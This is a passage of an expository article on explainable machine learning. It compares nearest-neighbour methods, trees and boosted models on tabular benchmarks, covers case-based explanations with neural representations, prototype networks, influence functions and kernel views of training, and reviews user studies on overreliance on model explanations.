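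The table shows the original 2025 results. "Combined" means the final model is a weighted average of several versions with different settings. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best model on each dataset was than the combined version's.

| Model | Elo, tuned | Elo, tuned and combined | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 607 | 684 | 45% |
| Linear model | 882 | 919 | 31% |
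| Forest | 1,150 | 1,201 | 15% |
| EBM | 1,236 | 1,292 | 14% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,450 | 1,532 | 8% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,349 | 1,569 | 6% |

k-NN came last. By these ratings, LightGBM should beat it on about 130 datasets for each one it loses. The average doesn't seem to conceal a few datasets on which k-NN excels, either. Erickson and colleagues also calculated a score that is 1 for the best entry on a dataset and 0 for any entry at or below the median. Averaged over all 51 datasets, k-NN's score was 0.000.

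Boosted trees and neural networks are close together at the top of the accuracy rankings. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux asked why tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. By June 2026, the leaders were foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many other datasets. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces that month's leaderboard, lists the foundation model TabPFN-3 at 1,673 points, RealMLP at 1,513, LightGBM at 1,433 and the EBM at 1,272.

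TabArena has no entry for a single decision tree, but both benchmarks include a linear model, which allows an indirect comparison. Small trees did about as well as linear regression on Billa and colleagues' numerical outcomes, and the linear model is about 600 points below LightGBM in TabArena. A small tree might be about as far behind, but this is a rough guess because the datasets and scoring differ.

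### Too few cases or a poor distance

k-NN can do badly because it has too few cases near the new one, or because its distance picks the wrong cases. The remedies are different, since more data helps with a shortage of cases but may do little for a distance that depends on irrelevant features.

Billa and colleagues' results suggest that a shortage of cases matters, because both k-NN and trees ranked higher on larger datasets. But large datasets may differ from small ones in other ways, and training on growing portions of the same dataset would test this more directly. k-NN did worse with more features, but this could be because the extra features spread the cases out, because they were irrelevant, or both.

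The k-NN entry in TabArena performs poorly partly because it uses a poor distance. It discards every categorical feature, such as a house's district, although most features are categorical in more than a quarter of the datasets. It also replaces missing numbers with zero, so a house with an unknown floor area is treated as having none. The description of its preprocessing doesn't mention rescaling, without which a feature with a large numerical range could dominate the distance.

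Billa and colleagues rescaled the numerical features and turned each category into a yes/no feature, and their k-NN did not differ significantly from linear regression in accuracy. In TabArena, the linear model should beat k-NN about four times out of five. The two results may differ partly because of the choice of datasets, but better preprocessing would probably have helped k-NN in TabArena. ModernNCA, a nearest-neighbour method that learns its distance with a neural network, scored 1,435 in TabArena, which suggests that k-NN's weaker results there are not due to predicting from neighbours as such.

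### Greedy and optimal trees

Greedy splitting may be another weakness of trees. An optimal tree has the best score on the training data of all trees within a depth limit. Comparing greedy trees with optimal trees of the same depth isolates the effect of greedy splitting, because both kinds can represent the same patterns.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) compared the two kinds of tree on 109 datasets. Optimal trees were more accurate on new cases when both kinds had the same depth limit, but greedy trees reached the same accuracy when they could grow deeper. Earlier work by Bertsimas and Dunn had put the advantage of optimal trees with the same depth limit at 1 to 2 percentage points on average. *MurTree* (2020) also reports that optimal trees of limited size generalise better than trees built by ordinary methods, and treats the size limit as a protection against overfitting.

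Greedy building therefore seems to make trees larger than necessary but only slightly less accurate. If real data often contained patterns like the earlier one, in which a garden's effect depends on location, greedy trees should be much less accurate than optimal ones, at least when there are many irrelevant features that they could split on instead. The modest gap suggests that such patterns are rare or that extra splits usually make up for them. A better search is also unlikely to make a single tree as accurate as boosted trees, because it improves accuracy no more than extra depth does.

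In Billa and colleagues' tests, optimal trees built with a method called GOSDT were slightly less accurate than ordinary trees. The optimal trees were also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building trees greedily. GOSDT minimises the training error plus a penalty for each leaf. The lowest penalty tested was 0.01, so an extra leaf had to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. GOSDT also did poorly when one answer was much more common than the other, and took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree.

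### Depth and the size of leaves

The depth at which a greedy tree catches up differs between datasets, so no single depth limit suits them all. Depth also affects how easily a person can use the tree's explanations, because each extra level adds a question to the path and can double the number of leaves. The numbers below assume 1,000 training cases spread evenly over the leaves.

| Questions on the path | Leaves | Training cases per leaf |
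|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 250 |
| 4 | 16 | about 63 |
| 6 | 64 | about 16 |
| 8 | 256 | about 4 |

A tree with two questions is easy to follow, but each leaf holds 250 comparable sales, too many for a buyer to read through. With eight questions, the path is much harder to keep in mind, but the leaf holds only four sales, which a buyer could look up in an afternoon. Averages of only four sales are also noisy, which can cancel out the benefit of finer groups.

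Optimal trees have a drawback for explanations by example, because their shorter paths can leave more cases in each leaf. If an optimal tree with four questions per path is as accurate as a greedy one with six, each of its leaves holds about four times as many cases. Billa and colleagues' yes/no trees had a similar drawback, because every leaf had to contain at least 1% of the training cases, which is at least 100 cases per leaf in a training set of 10,000.

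### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that models should be interpretable from the start, instead of being black boxes that people try to explain afterwards. In response to the objection that this would sacrifice accuracy, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box, and says most people don't try to build one.

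The EBM is the best evidence for this view in these tests. It scored higher than a tuned forest in TabArena and is much easier to understand. Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, in which black boxes were best on 14 of 20 datasets but only slightly ahead of the strongest interpretable models.

The best black boxes, however, regularly beat the EBM. By the 2025 ratings, LightGBM should beat it on about four datasets out of five, and by the June 2026 ratings, TabPFN-3 should beat it on about ten out of eleven. These odds make the gap look bigger than it is, because a model that is only slightly better on every dataset wins every time. The errors are more informative. On average, the best model's error was 14% lower than the EBM's and 8% lower than LightGBM's, so the EBM is less accurate than LightGBM, but not by much.

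A benchmark cannot refute the claim that a good interpretable model exists, because there might be one that nobody has tested. Erickson and colleagues also did not design new features for the datasets, and they note that doing so could change the ranking. A well-chosen feature, such as the walking time to the nearest station, might help a simple model more than a complex one that can approximate it from the existing features.

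But the EBM explains its predictions by feature. It can show how much floor area adds to a price, but it doesn't offer a short list of comparable sales. The results therefore support Rudin's argument well for models that explain by feature, but very little for plain k-NN, whose error was far above that of the best model. For yes/no outcomes, choosing k-NN or a small tree over most other interpretable models seems to sacrifice little accuracy.

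### What average ranks leave out

An average rank shows how often a method beats others, but not by how much. It also combines results from different kinds of problem. *Position* (2026) counts 38 classification tasks in TabArena and only 13 regression tasks, and analyses the two types separately. The overall ratings therefore depend more on how well methods predict categories than on how well they predict numbers such as prices.

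The results also depend on how researchers choose the test cases. TabArena splits each dataset at random, so a house in the test set may have neighbours from its own street in the training data. A company valuing houses in a new town has no such neighbours, so k-NN could do much worse there than on a random split. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, including some where whole groups of cases, such as all those from one hospital, were missing from the training data. Foundation models did best on small datasets with random splits, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on grouped data and on very large datasets. The paper didn't test k-NN or single trees.

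Accuracy benchmarks also don't measure how well people understand a model. Billa and colleagues compared model sizes only within a family, for example ordinary trees with optimal trees, because no accepted measure works across families. They note that decision trees count as hard to interpret under the criteria used by Kruschel and colleagues, contrary to what most people assume. Few house buyers would read 100 past sales to check one price, but Billa and colleagues count k-NN as interpretable in their benchmark even with k = 100.

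## Experiments that combine nearest neighbours with neural networks

As the parity example showed, k-NN can work with few cases if it has the right feature, but somebody has to think of that feature. A neural network can learn features from data, so many experiments use a network to measure similarity and k-NN to make the prediction. The combination is often about as accurate as the network alone, and every prediction still comes from past cases. But the network now determines which cases count as similar, and its calculations are hard to interpret.

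### Nearest neighbours on a learned representation

The basic method has four steps.

1. Train a neural network, either on the task itself or on a more general one.
2. Run every training case through the network and record the numbers that one of its last layers produces. This list of numbers is the case's representation. Store it with the case's outcome.
3. Run the new case through the same network to get its representation.
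4. Find the k stored representations closest to it, and average their outcomes or take a vote.

The proofs about regions still apply, since k-NN needs a stored case in each region where the answer differs. But the regions are now in the network's representation, where inputs that look very different can be close together. In the extreme case, a network that computed parity exactly could represent each string by a single 0 or 1. Two stored strings would then be enough, but only because the network had already solved the problem.

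Experiments with photographs show how a better representation reduces the number of cases needed. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, stored up to 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They computed the representations with DinoV2, a family of networks that learn from images without labels, and varied both the size of the network and the number of stored photographs. These combinations were about equally accurate:

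| Parameters in the network | Stored photographs |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 1,280,000 |
| 86 million | about 150,000 |
| 300 million | about 70,000 |

With the largest network, k-NN classified 59% of new photographs correctly using a single stored photograph per class. The network's representation therefore lets k-NN work with far fewer stored examples, but the network first had to learn from a large collection of images.

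With all 1.28 million photographs stored, k-NN was right 83.5% of the time. A linear classifier, which stores no cases, reached 86.3% on the same representation. Keeping the link to cases therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on ordinary photographs, and by more than twelve on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult ones (58.8% against 71.3%). On sketches, k-NN did slightly better than the linear classifier.

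When all neighbours had equal votes, accuracy fell as the number of neighbours, k, grew, because distant neighbours had too much influence. Geirhos and colleagues solved this by weighting votes by rank, so that closer neighbours counted more.

### A learned distance for tabular data

ModernNCA, which came close to boosted trees in the accuracy tests of the previous section, trains its network specifically to make neighbours useful. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, developed it from a method of 2004 that learns a distance for k-NN. Instead of choosing k neighbours, ModernNCA gives every training case a weight:

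wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−dₙ))

Here dᵢ is the distance between the representations of the new case and training case i. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the prediction is still an average of past outcomes. Training adjusts the network so that these averages predict the training cases well, with each case left out of its own average.

This lets the network control how many cases receive substantial weight. Suppose it represents a house by a single number, either a tenth of the floor area or the full floor area. The weights for the 84-square-metre house from the first section are as follows.

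| Floor area (m²) | Price (thousand) | Weight, area ÷ 10 | Weight, area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 120 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 140 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 260 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 110 | 280 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 120 | 300 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Prediction | | 193 | 154 |
| Effective number of neighbours | | 3.9 | 1.3 |

Both representations rank the houses in the same order, but stretching the scale puts nearly all the weight on one house. A real network can stretch some parts of the data more than others, so one prediction may depend on three past cases and another on three hundred. Ye and colleagues don't report how concentrated the weights are, so it is hard to judge how readable the lists would be.

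They compared ModernNCA with 20 other methods on 300 datasets, 200 with categorical outcomes and 100 with numerical outcomes. The table shows how often ModernNCA was significantly better or worse than four of those methods.

| Compared with | ModernNCA better | No significant difference | ModernNCA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Forest | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 45% | 23% | 32% |
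| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 38% | 27% | 35% |

This strengthens the earlier evidence from TabArena that plain k-NN's main problem on tabular data is its distance.

Some of the improvement comes from using all the cases instead of a short list of neighbours. Ye and colleagues tested a simpler, linear version on 27 classification datasets. Replacing an ordinary k-NN vote on the learned representation with weights for all cases improved the average rank among six methods from 3.19 to 2.96. This gain is small, and a user who wants five comparable sales might be willing to give it up.

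Replacing the deep network with a linear projection worsened the average rank only slightly for numerical outcomes such as prices (from 2.33 to 2.43), but more for categories (from 2.33 to 2.78). A linear projection is easier to inspect because each number in the representation is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs. However, the linear version in this comparison first put the numerical features through a non-linear encoding, which makes it harder to inspect.

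TabR, an earlier method that also retrieves neighbours, ties its predictions less directly to their outcomes. It adds a learned correction to each neighbour's outcome, combines the total with the new case's own representation, and passes the result through another network. The neighbours influence the prediction, but averaging their outcomes does not reproduce it. ModernNCA, the more traceable method, was significantly more accurate than TabR on 41% of the datasets and less accurate on 23%.

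### Wrapper boxes for language models

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) applied the four-step method to text. They trained three language models (BART, DeBERTa and Flan-T5) on two tasks, then replaced each model's final layer with a simpler model that predicts from cases. One task was to recognise toxic statements (6,980 training statements). The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (549,361 training pairs).

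The experiments tested k-NN with k = 5, a decision tree, and a clustering method that keeps one centre per class and gives a new case the label of the closest centre. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three language models and the change in percentage points after the replacement.

| | Toxic statements | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 80.9% to 82.8% | 90.3% to 91.8% |
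| Change with k-NN | 0.0 to +1.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| Change with a tree | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 |
| Change with cluster centres | −1.0 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −0.1 |

None of the k-NN changes in accuracy was statistically significant. With DeBERTa, however, k-NN found only 68% of the toxic statements, compared with 74% for the original model, a difference that could matter to a moderator. Fewer false alarms offset the missed statements in the overall accuracy.

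Replacing more than half a million sentence pairs with three cluster centres lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the network must already have grouped the cases by class. k-NN only identified which group each new case fell into. In such a representation, the five nearest neighbours may be little more than five examples of the predicted class.

The stored cases also make the groups look better separated than they are. For the toxic statements, only 155 of the 6,980 training cases (2%) fell in the cluster of the opposite label, but the same method was wrong on about 18% of new statements. This is probably because the network learned from the training labels, so it placed each training statement partly according to its own label. If someone had mislabelled a harmless statement as toxic, training might have moved it in among the toxic ones, where it would look like a typical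 example.

Su and colleagues also tested whether people could use the cases to contest a decision. For each prediction, they removed the closest stored cases that supported it until the answer changed. With k-NN the answer always changed eventually, but they had to remove a median of 211 statements in the first task and about 78 pairs in the second. Only five neighbours vote, but when one is removed the next closest case replaces it, and many of those cases have the same label. Someone trying to overturn a decision would usually have to discredit dozens or hundreds of cases. Su and colleagues note that needing so many removals can also be a sign of a robust model.

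If only the closest case is shown, its label can contradict the prediction. One statement in their examples opposed public services for people who cannot help themselves. Its nearest neighbour, a very similar statement, was labelled "harmful", but k-NN classified the statement as harmless because most of its five nearest neighbours were labelled harmless.

The method also worked with larger language models that had no training on the task, including Llama 3 and Mistral. k-NN raised accuracy on toxic statements from 72% to 77% with Llama 3 and from 69% to 79% with Mistral. The comparison favours k-NN, because it had thousands of labelled examples and the models answering directly had none. k-NN on the raw representations could do much worse, so Su and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression and used its output as the new representation. With only two possible answers, this output amounts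 to a single score, so the "nearest" statements are those with the most similar toxicity scores, whatever they are about.

### Adding, deleting and correcting stored cases

A big advantage of stored cases is that they can be changed without retraining the network. Geirhos and colleagues added photographs from 64 new classes to a store that covered the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The system classified about 87% of new photographs from the added classes correctly, choosing among all 1,064 classes. Accuracy on the original classes changed by at most 0.04 percentage points.

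A few examples were often enough for the system to recognise a new class. In a test with 10,000 species of animals and plants, Geirhos and colleagues left out one species at a time and then gradually added its photographs. Before any were added, the system placed 35% of the new species' photographs in the right genus (a group of closely related species). Adding five to ten photographs greatly improved its accuracy in identifying the species.

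Deleting a case is just as simple, but it removes all of the case's influence only if the network never trained on it. Otherwise, the case also shaped the network's representation, and deleting the stored copy doesn't undo that. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest training the network on public data and keeping any data that someone may later want to delete in the store. The networks in *Wrapper Boxes* learned from the same cases that k-NN later consulted, so deleting a stored case would not remove all of its influence.

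The same reservation applies to correcting outcomes. The case weights still show how a corrected price changes the final average, but if the network was also trained on the wrong price, only retraining it shows the full effect.

The store also makes it easy to find unhelpful cases. Geirhos and colleagues classified each training photograph using the others, counted how often each neighbour had contributed to a wrong answer, and reduced the weight of those that had done so most often. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.6% to 84.1%, but the procedure needs just one pass over the training data. Testing each photograph by retraining a network without it would have meant training 1.28 million networks.

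Looking up the neighbours can also explain mistakes. Several of the system's apparent errors on ImageNet-A were sensible, such as predicting "fence" when the listed answer was "teddy bear". The neighbours all looked reasonable, which suggests that some of the test labels were wrong. In their largest experiment, though, Geirhos and colleagues filled the store with up to about a billion photographs labelled by another network, so tracing a prediction to its neighbours leads to that network's labels, which nobody has checked one by one.

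### When no single case contains the answer

Nearest-neighbour language models apply the same idea to the next word in a text. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced them and reported much better word prediction than standard language models achieved. The store contains a representation of each position in a large collection of text, together with the word that followed. To continue a new text, the system finds similar positions and combines their next words with the network's own prediction:

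probability of a word = λ × (probability from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the network)

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each prediction used 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours, and their weight, λ, was between 0.1 and 0.3. The neighbours explain a prediction poorly, because there are far too many to read and at least 70% of the probability comes from the network.

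The stores improved word prediction on similar text. They also helped somewhat, though unevenly, with tasks that mainly require matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive. With the general store, Llama 3 improved from 64% to 71% on one test of whether a sentence follows from a text, but fell from 71% to 61% on another.

Some gains had little to do with retrieving relevant cases. Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews rose from 79.7% to 82.6% when it used the mathematics textbooks. In one example where the neighbours led to the right answer, Geng and colleagues found that the retrieved passages had nothing to do with the review but happened to continue with positive words.

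On tasks that require several steps, the stores mostly made results slightly worse. These are the scores for Llama 3.

| Task | Network alone | With general text | With mathematics textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 45.7 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

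In one question, the system had to name an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The two facts were in separate paragraphs. The neighbours matched the part about *Stargate*, and the system named the wrong member of its cast. Another question was how many instruments there were in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The network alone correctly answered 11. The neighbours were passages about routes and passwords that happened to continue with numbers, and the system answered 10 when it used them.

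Poor retrieval is part of the problem. When Geng and colleagues ensured that the right answer was among the neighbours, Llama 3's score on HotpotQA doubled to about 50, and its accuracy on a set of elementary science questions rose from 56% to 96%. Even then, the model missed about half the marks on HotpotQA, because other neighbours supported other words.

The instrument question has the same difficulty as the earlier images of two shapes, because a store of past texts is unlikely to contain this particular combination of instruments. If the network has already counted the instruments, its representation may lead to texts that continue with "11", but the neighbours then add nothing to the network's own result. If it hasn't counted them, retrieving neighbours cannot replace the counting. This argument applies to models of any size, but the measured losses might depend on size, and Geng and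 colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger models. Their models are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

One alternative is to give the neighbours to a network as input. Geirhos and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash each new photograph together with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. It was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for k-NN and 69.6% for Gemini without the neighbours. The neighbours clearly helped, but this system has no case weights, so a user could read all 50 labels and still not know how Gemini had used them.

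### What the network counts as similar

When k-NN uses floor area and age, it is easy to see why two houses are neighbours, but a learned representation may consist of thousands of unnamed numbers. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the nearest neighbour of a sentence pair about two women holding packages was a pair about two boys showing their tongues. The match makes sense because the second sentence of each pair repeats part of the first, but the reader has to work this out. A less obvious match could be an analogy or an accident, and the list of neighbours would not show which.

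Prototype networks try to make the similarity visible. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*, classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. For 200 species of birds, it learned ten such parts, called prototypes, per species. Training has three stages:

1. The network learns a representation in which patches of each photograph lie close to prototypes of the right species and far from those of other species.
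2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch of a real training photograph of its species, so that a user can look at it.
3. The final layer learns how much each prototype should count.

To classify a new bird, ProtoPNet finds the patch of the photograph most similar to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.45 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network can show both heads next to the new bird. Compared with the same networks without prototypes, accuracy was higher for two of the six and at most 3.5 percentage points lower for the rest.

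A review of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. But a user also has to understand why the network scores two patches as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that patches with a high similarity score can look very different to a person.

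In one experiment, researchers changed photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the prototype of a bird's head to the new bird's stomach. They could move at least one of the five best matches to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of the photographs they tried with one version of ProtoPNet, and in 93% with another.

Someone has to manipulate a photograph deliberately to cause this. Their other experiment is more worrying because the same thing could happen by accident if the training photographs came from different sources. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The networks were right 80–82% of the time on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% of the time on the uncompressed originals. They had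 learned to recognise species partly by compression marks, but the explanations showed heads and wings.

These explanations were faithful in that the network had compared those patches and used the resulting scores. A user would still have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the two pictures don't show that the compression had raised the score. A birdwatcher might notice something odd, but Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where doctors may be looking for patterns that nobody knows yet.

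Both problems have partial remedies. For one network, training on deliberately disturbed photographs reduced the success rate of the first manipulation from 99.5% to 34%, but also lowered accuracy from 76% to 56%. Compressing random training photographs of all species largely solved the JPEG problem and left accuracy on the originals at 76% to 78%. However, this works only if the developers already suspect compression. Testing whether people can judge such matches requires experiments with users.

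### Influence functions and retraining

Other methods leave the network as it is and look for the responsible training cases afterwards. The best known are influence functions, an older tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. They estimate how the error on a new case would change if somebody removed one training case and trained the model again. For n training cases, the estimate is

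change in error ≈ (1/n) × g(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(removed)

where g is the gradient of a case's error, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase it fastest. H describes how the average training error curves around the trained parameters. A positive result means that the removed case had helped.

The leaf of three small houses from the first section shows how the estimate works. Its only parameter is the average price, 120 thousand. Removing the house that sold for 140 thousand lowers the average by 10 thousand, to 110 thousand. The same approximation, applied to this average, predicts a drop of about 6.7 thousand, a third of the difference between 140 and 120 thousand. The error arises because the approximation treats removing a third of the data as a tiny change. With 3,000 houses, it would be almost exact.

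Neural networks cause worse problems. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that they usually violate the assumptions that make the formula well defined, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. The results are also very sensitive to randomness in retraining. Two runs on the same data can produce different networks, and this difference can hide the effect of a single case.

Influence functions can also miss the effect of removing several cases together. Suppose the training data for a 1-NN model includes the sale of the 70-square-metre house twice. Removing either copy alone leaves the prediction for the 84-square-metre house at 140 thousand, so each copy seems to have no influence. Removing both raises the prediction to 260 thousand.

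To test such methods, researchers retrain a network on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the estimated effects of its cases and compare the total with the retrained network's error. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls the correlation between these totals and errors the linear datamodelling score. Perfect estimates give a score of 1.

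*MAGIC* (2025) came very close to this when retraining left out only 1% of the data, while the earlier methods it compared often scored below 0.4. Its score fell when retraining left out 20%. As in the example of the duplicated sale, a sum of separate effects cannot describe how cases depend on each other, and this matters more as more cases are removed.

Developers can now get good estimates of how a network would change if they removed a small part of its training data, at least in the settings that *MAGIC* tested. These estimates are useful for finding harmful data, but they explain a prediction differently from a list of neighbours. They don't provide outcomes that a user could average to get the prediction, and the cases with the largest estimated effects need not resemble the new case.

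### Domingos's kernel machines

In 2020 Pedro Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, which adds up contributions from training cases, weighted by their similarity to the new case. This can make neural networks sound like a complicated form of k-NN. The argument is short and easiest to follow for squared error.

1. In each training step, every training case pushes the network's parameters in the direction that would raise its own prediction, or in the opposite direction if the prediction is too high. The strength of the push is proportional to its current error.
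2. A push from training case i also changes the prediction for a new case x. If the steps are very small, the change is proportional to K(x, xᵢ), which measures how far the two cases' predictions respond to the same parameters in the same way.
3. Adding up all the steps gives the final prediction:

prediction for x = prediction before training + a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here each K is a total over all of training, and each a is an average of that case's errors during training. The result is exact for infinitely small training steps and approximate for real training.

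This is a real link between predictions and training cases, but K need not measure resemblance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model has one parameter, the price per square metre. Its prediction responds to that parameter in proportion to floor area, so K for two houses is the product of their areas. By this measure, the most "similar" of the six sales to the 84-square-metre house is the 120-square-metre house, with a K of 10,080. The 70-square-metre house, which is the nearest neighbour of the 84-square-metre house, has a K of only 5,880. The largest house ranks first for every new house, even a studio of 20 square metres.

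In a network with millions of parameters, K compares millions of responses at every step of training, so a reader cannot check it. The coefficients are also hard to use, because each one comes from the errors the network made on that case during training, not from the recorded outcome alone, and can be negative. Each coefficient also depends on the new case, because errors count more when K between the two cases is large, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each training case has one coefficient for all predictions.

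Domingos's formula also does not give fixed case weights like those of boosted trees, because changing an outcome changes the network's errors, the path of training and usually the kernel K. The formula also starts from the network's prediction before training, which depends on random parameters and not on any case.

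## Experiments on how people use examples and feature scores

People who receive a prediction with an explanation still have to decide whether to follow the prediction. Researchers test how well they decide by giving them a series of cases, some of which the model gets wrong. An explanation should ideally help people accept the right predictions and reject the wrong ones, but it often makes them accept more of both. Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong.

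In several of these experiments, participants answer each question twice, before and after they see the model's prediction. This gives two useful measures:

- how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the model's right one
- how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the model is wrong

A person who always follows the model scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive raises the first score and lowers the second.

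### Examples that reveal the model's mistakes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared examples with feature scores on two tasks. In one, participants used facts such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the other, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. A forest made the predictions for each task.

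The 26 participants, most with technical backgrounds, each did one of the two tasks. They judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the model's help, eight with each kind of explanation. The feature scores came from LIME, which approximates the model near each case with a simple linear formula. The examples were the two nearest training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases the model got wrong, so it was right on only 10 of the 16 (62.5%).

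The counts of decisions they report give these percentages of correct answers:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no help | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income, feature scores | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income, examples | 91% | 38% | 71% |
| Biographies, no help | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Biographies, feature scores | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Biographies, examples | 85% | 49% | 71% |

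Feature scores and examples both helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature scores roughly halved the participants' accuracy, while examples left it almost unchanged. People with examples did better than people alone or the model alone. They also weren't just copying the neighbours' true answers, which would have made them right about 60% of the time. But each task had only 13 participants, and the improvement over no help was statistically significant for the biographies but narrowly missed significance for income.

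The counts also show where the benefit came from. Sometimes participants could see that the model had been wrong about both displayed examples. The next table combines both tasks and includes only instances where the model was wrong about the new case too.

| Explanation | Decisions | Right before help | Right after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, model wrong about both | 23 | 65% | 87% |
| Examples, model wrong about one or neither | 55 | 42% | 25% |
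| Feature scores | 78 | 40% | 21% |

When the examples did not show two mistakes by the model, they misled people about as much as feature scores did. Two visible mistakes were a reliable warning, because they never appeared in the 130 decisions where the model was right about the new case. These are small numbers from a few people, but they suggest that participants benefited mainly from seeing the model fail on similar cases.

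Participants thought aloud, and their comments fit this interpretation. Most were eager to reject a prediction once they saw that the model had been wrong about both examples. Some also learned from the examples' content. One participant correctly rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of prestigious art venues as two professors' biographies.

Feature scores gave people less to base their decisions on than examples did. A few participants noticed when some scores supported a prediction and others opposed it, but this did not reliably indicate that the model was wrong. Another participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". In ten decisions about biographies, people switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one after seeing feature scores. In four of those decisions, they followed the prediction even though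 they disagreed with the explanation.

However, when participants started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to its answer less often when shown examples than when shown feature scores, especially for biographies (58% versus 72%).

### Examples that agree with a mistake

Examples did less well in a larger experiment with photographs. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to name the species of birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species to help them. A model suggested a species for each photograph and was right about seven of them. Each participant saw the suggestions in one of four forms: alone, with the important pixels highlighted, with the two most similar training photographs, or with both the highlighting and the training photographs.

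| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched to right advice | Kept right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41% | 89% |
| Feature highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33% | 84% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49% | 79% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50% | 73% |

The two groups that saw examples accepted more correct advice than the group that saw only highlighting, a statistically significant difference. They also stuck to their own correct answers significantly less often than people who saw no explanation, but not significantly less often than the highlighting group. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points both with examples and with no explanation.

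The same two measures for Chen and colleagues' tasks show how differently examples worked in the two experiments.

| | Switched to right advice: feature scores | Switched to right advice: examples | Kept right answer: feature scores | Kept right answer: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 71% | 67% | 43% | 50% |
| Biographies | 72% | 58% | 41% | 75% |
| Birds | 33% | 49% | 84% | 79% |

Examples made people follow the model less than feature scores did on the income and biography tasks, and more on the bird task. The direction of these differences is informative, but how much people followed the model is hard to compare across tasks.

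A likely reason is that the bird examples rarely gave participants reason to doubt a wrong suggestion. Casolin and colleagues left out the examples' labels so that this group wouldn't have more information than the others. For four of the model's five wrong suggestions, both examples belonged to the species it had wrongly suggested. Participants saw two birds that looked much like the new one and matched the reference picture of the wrong species. The examples were good evidence that the new bird resembled that species, but that resemblance is probably why the model made the mistake.

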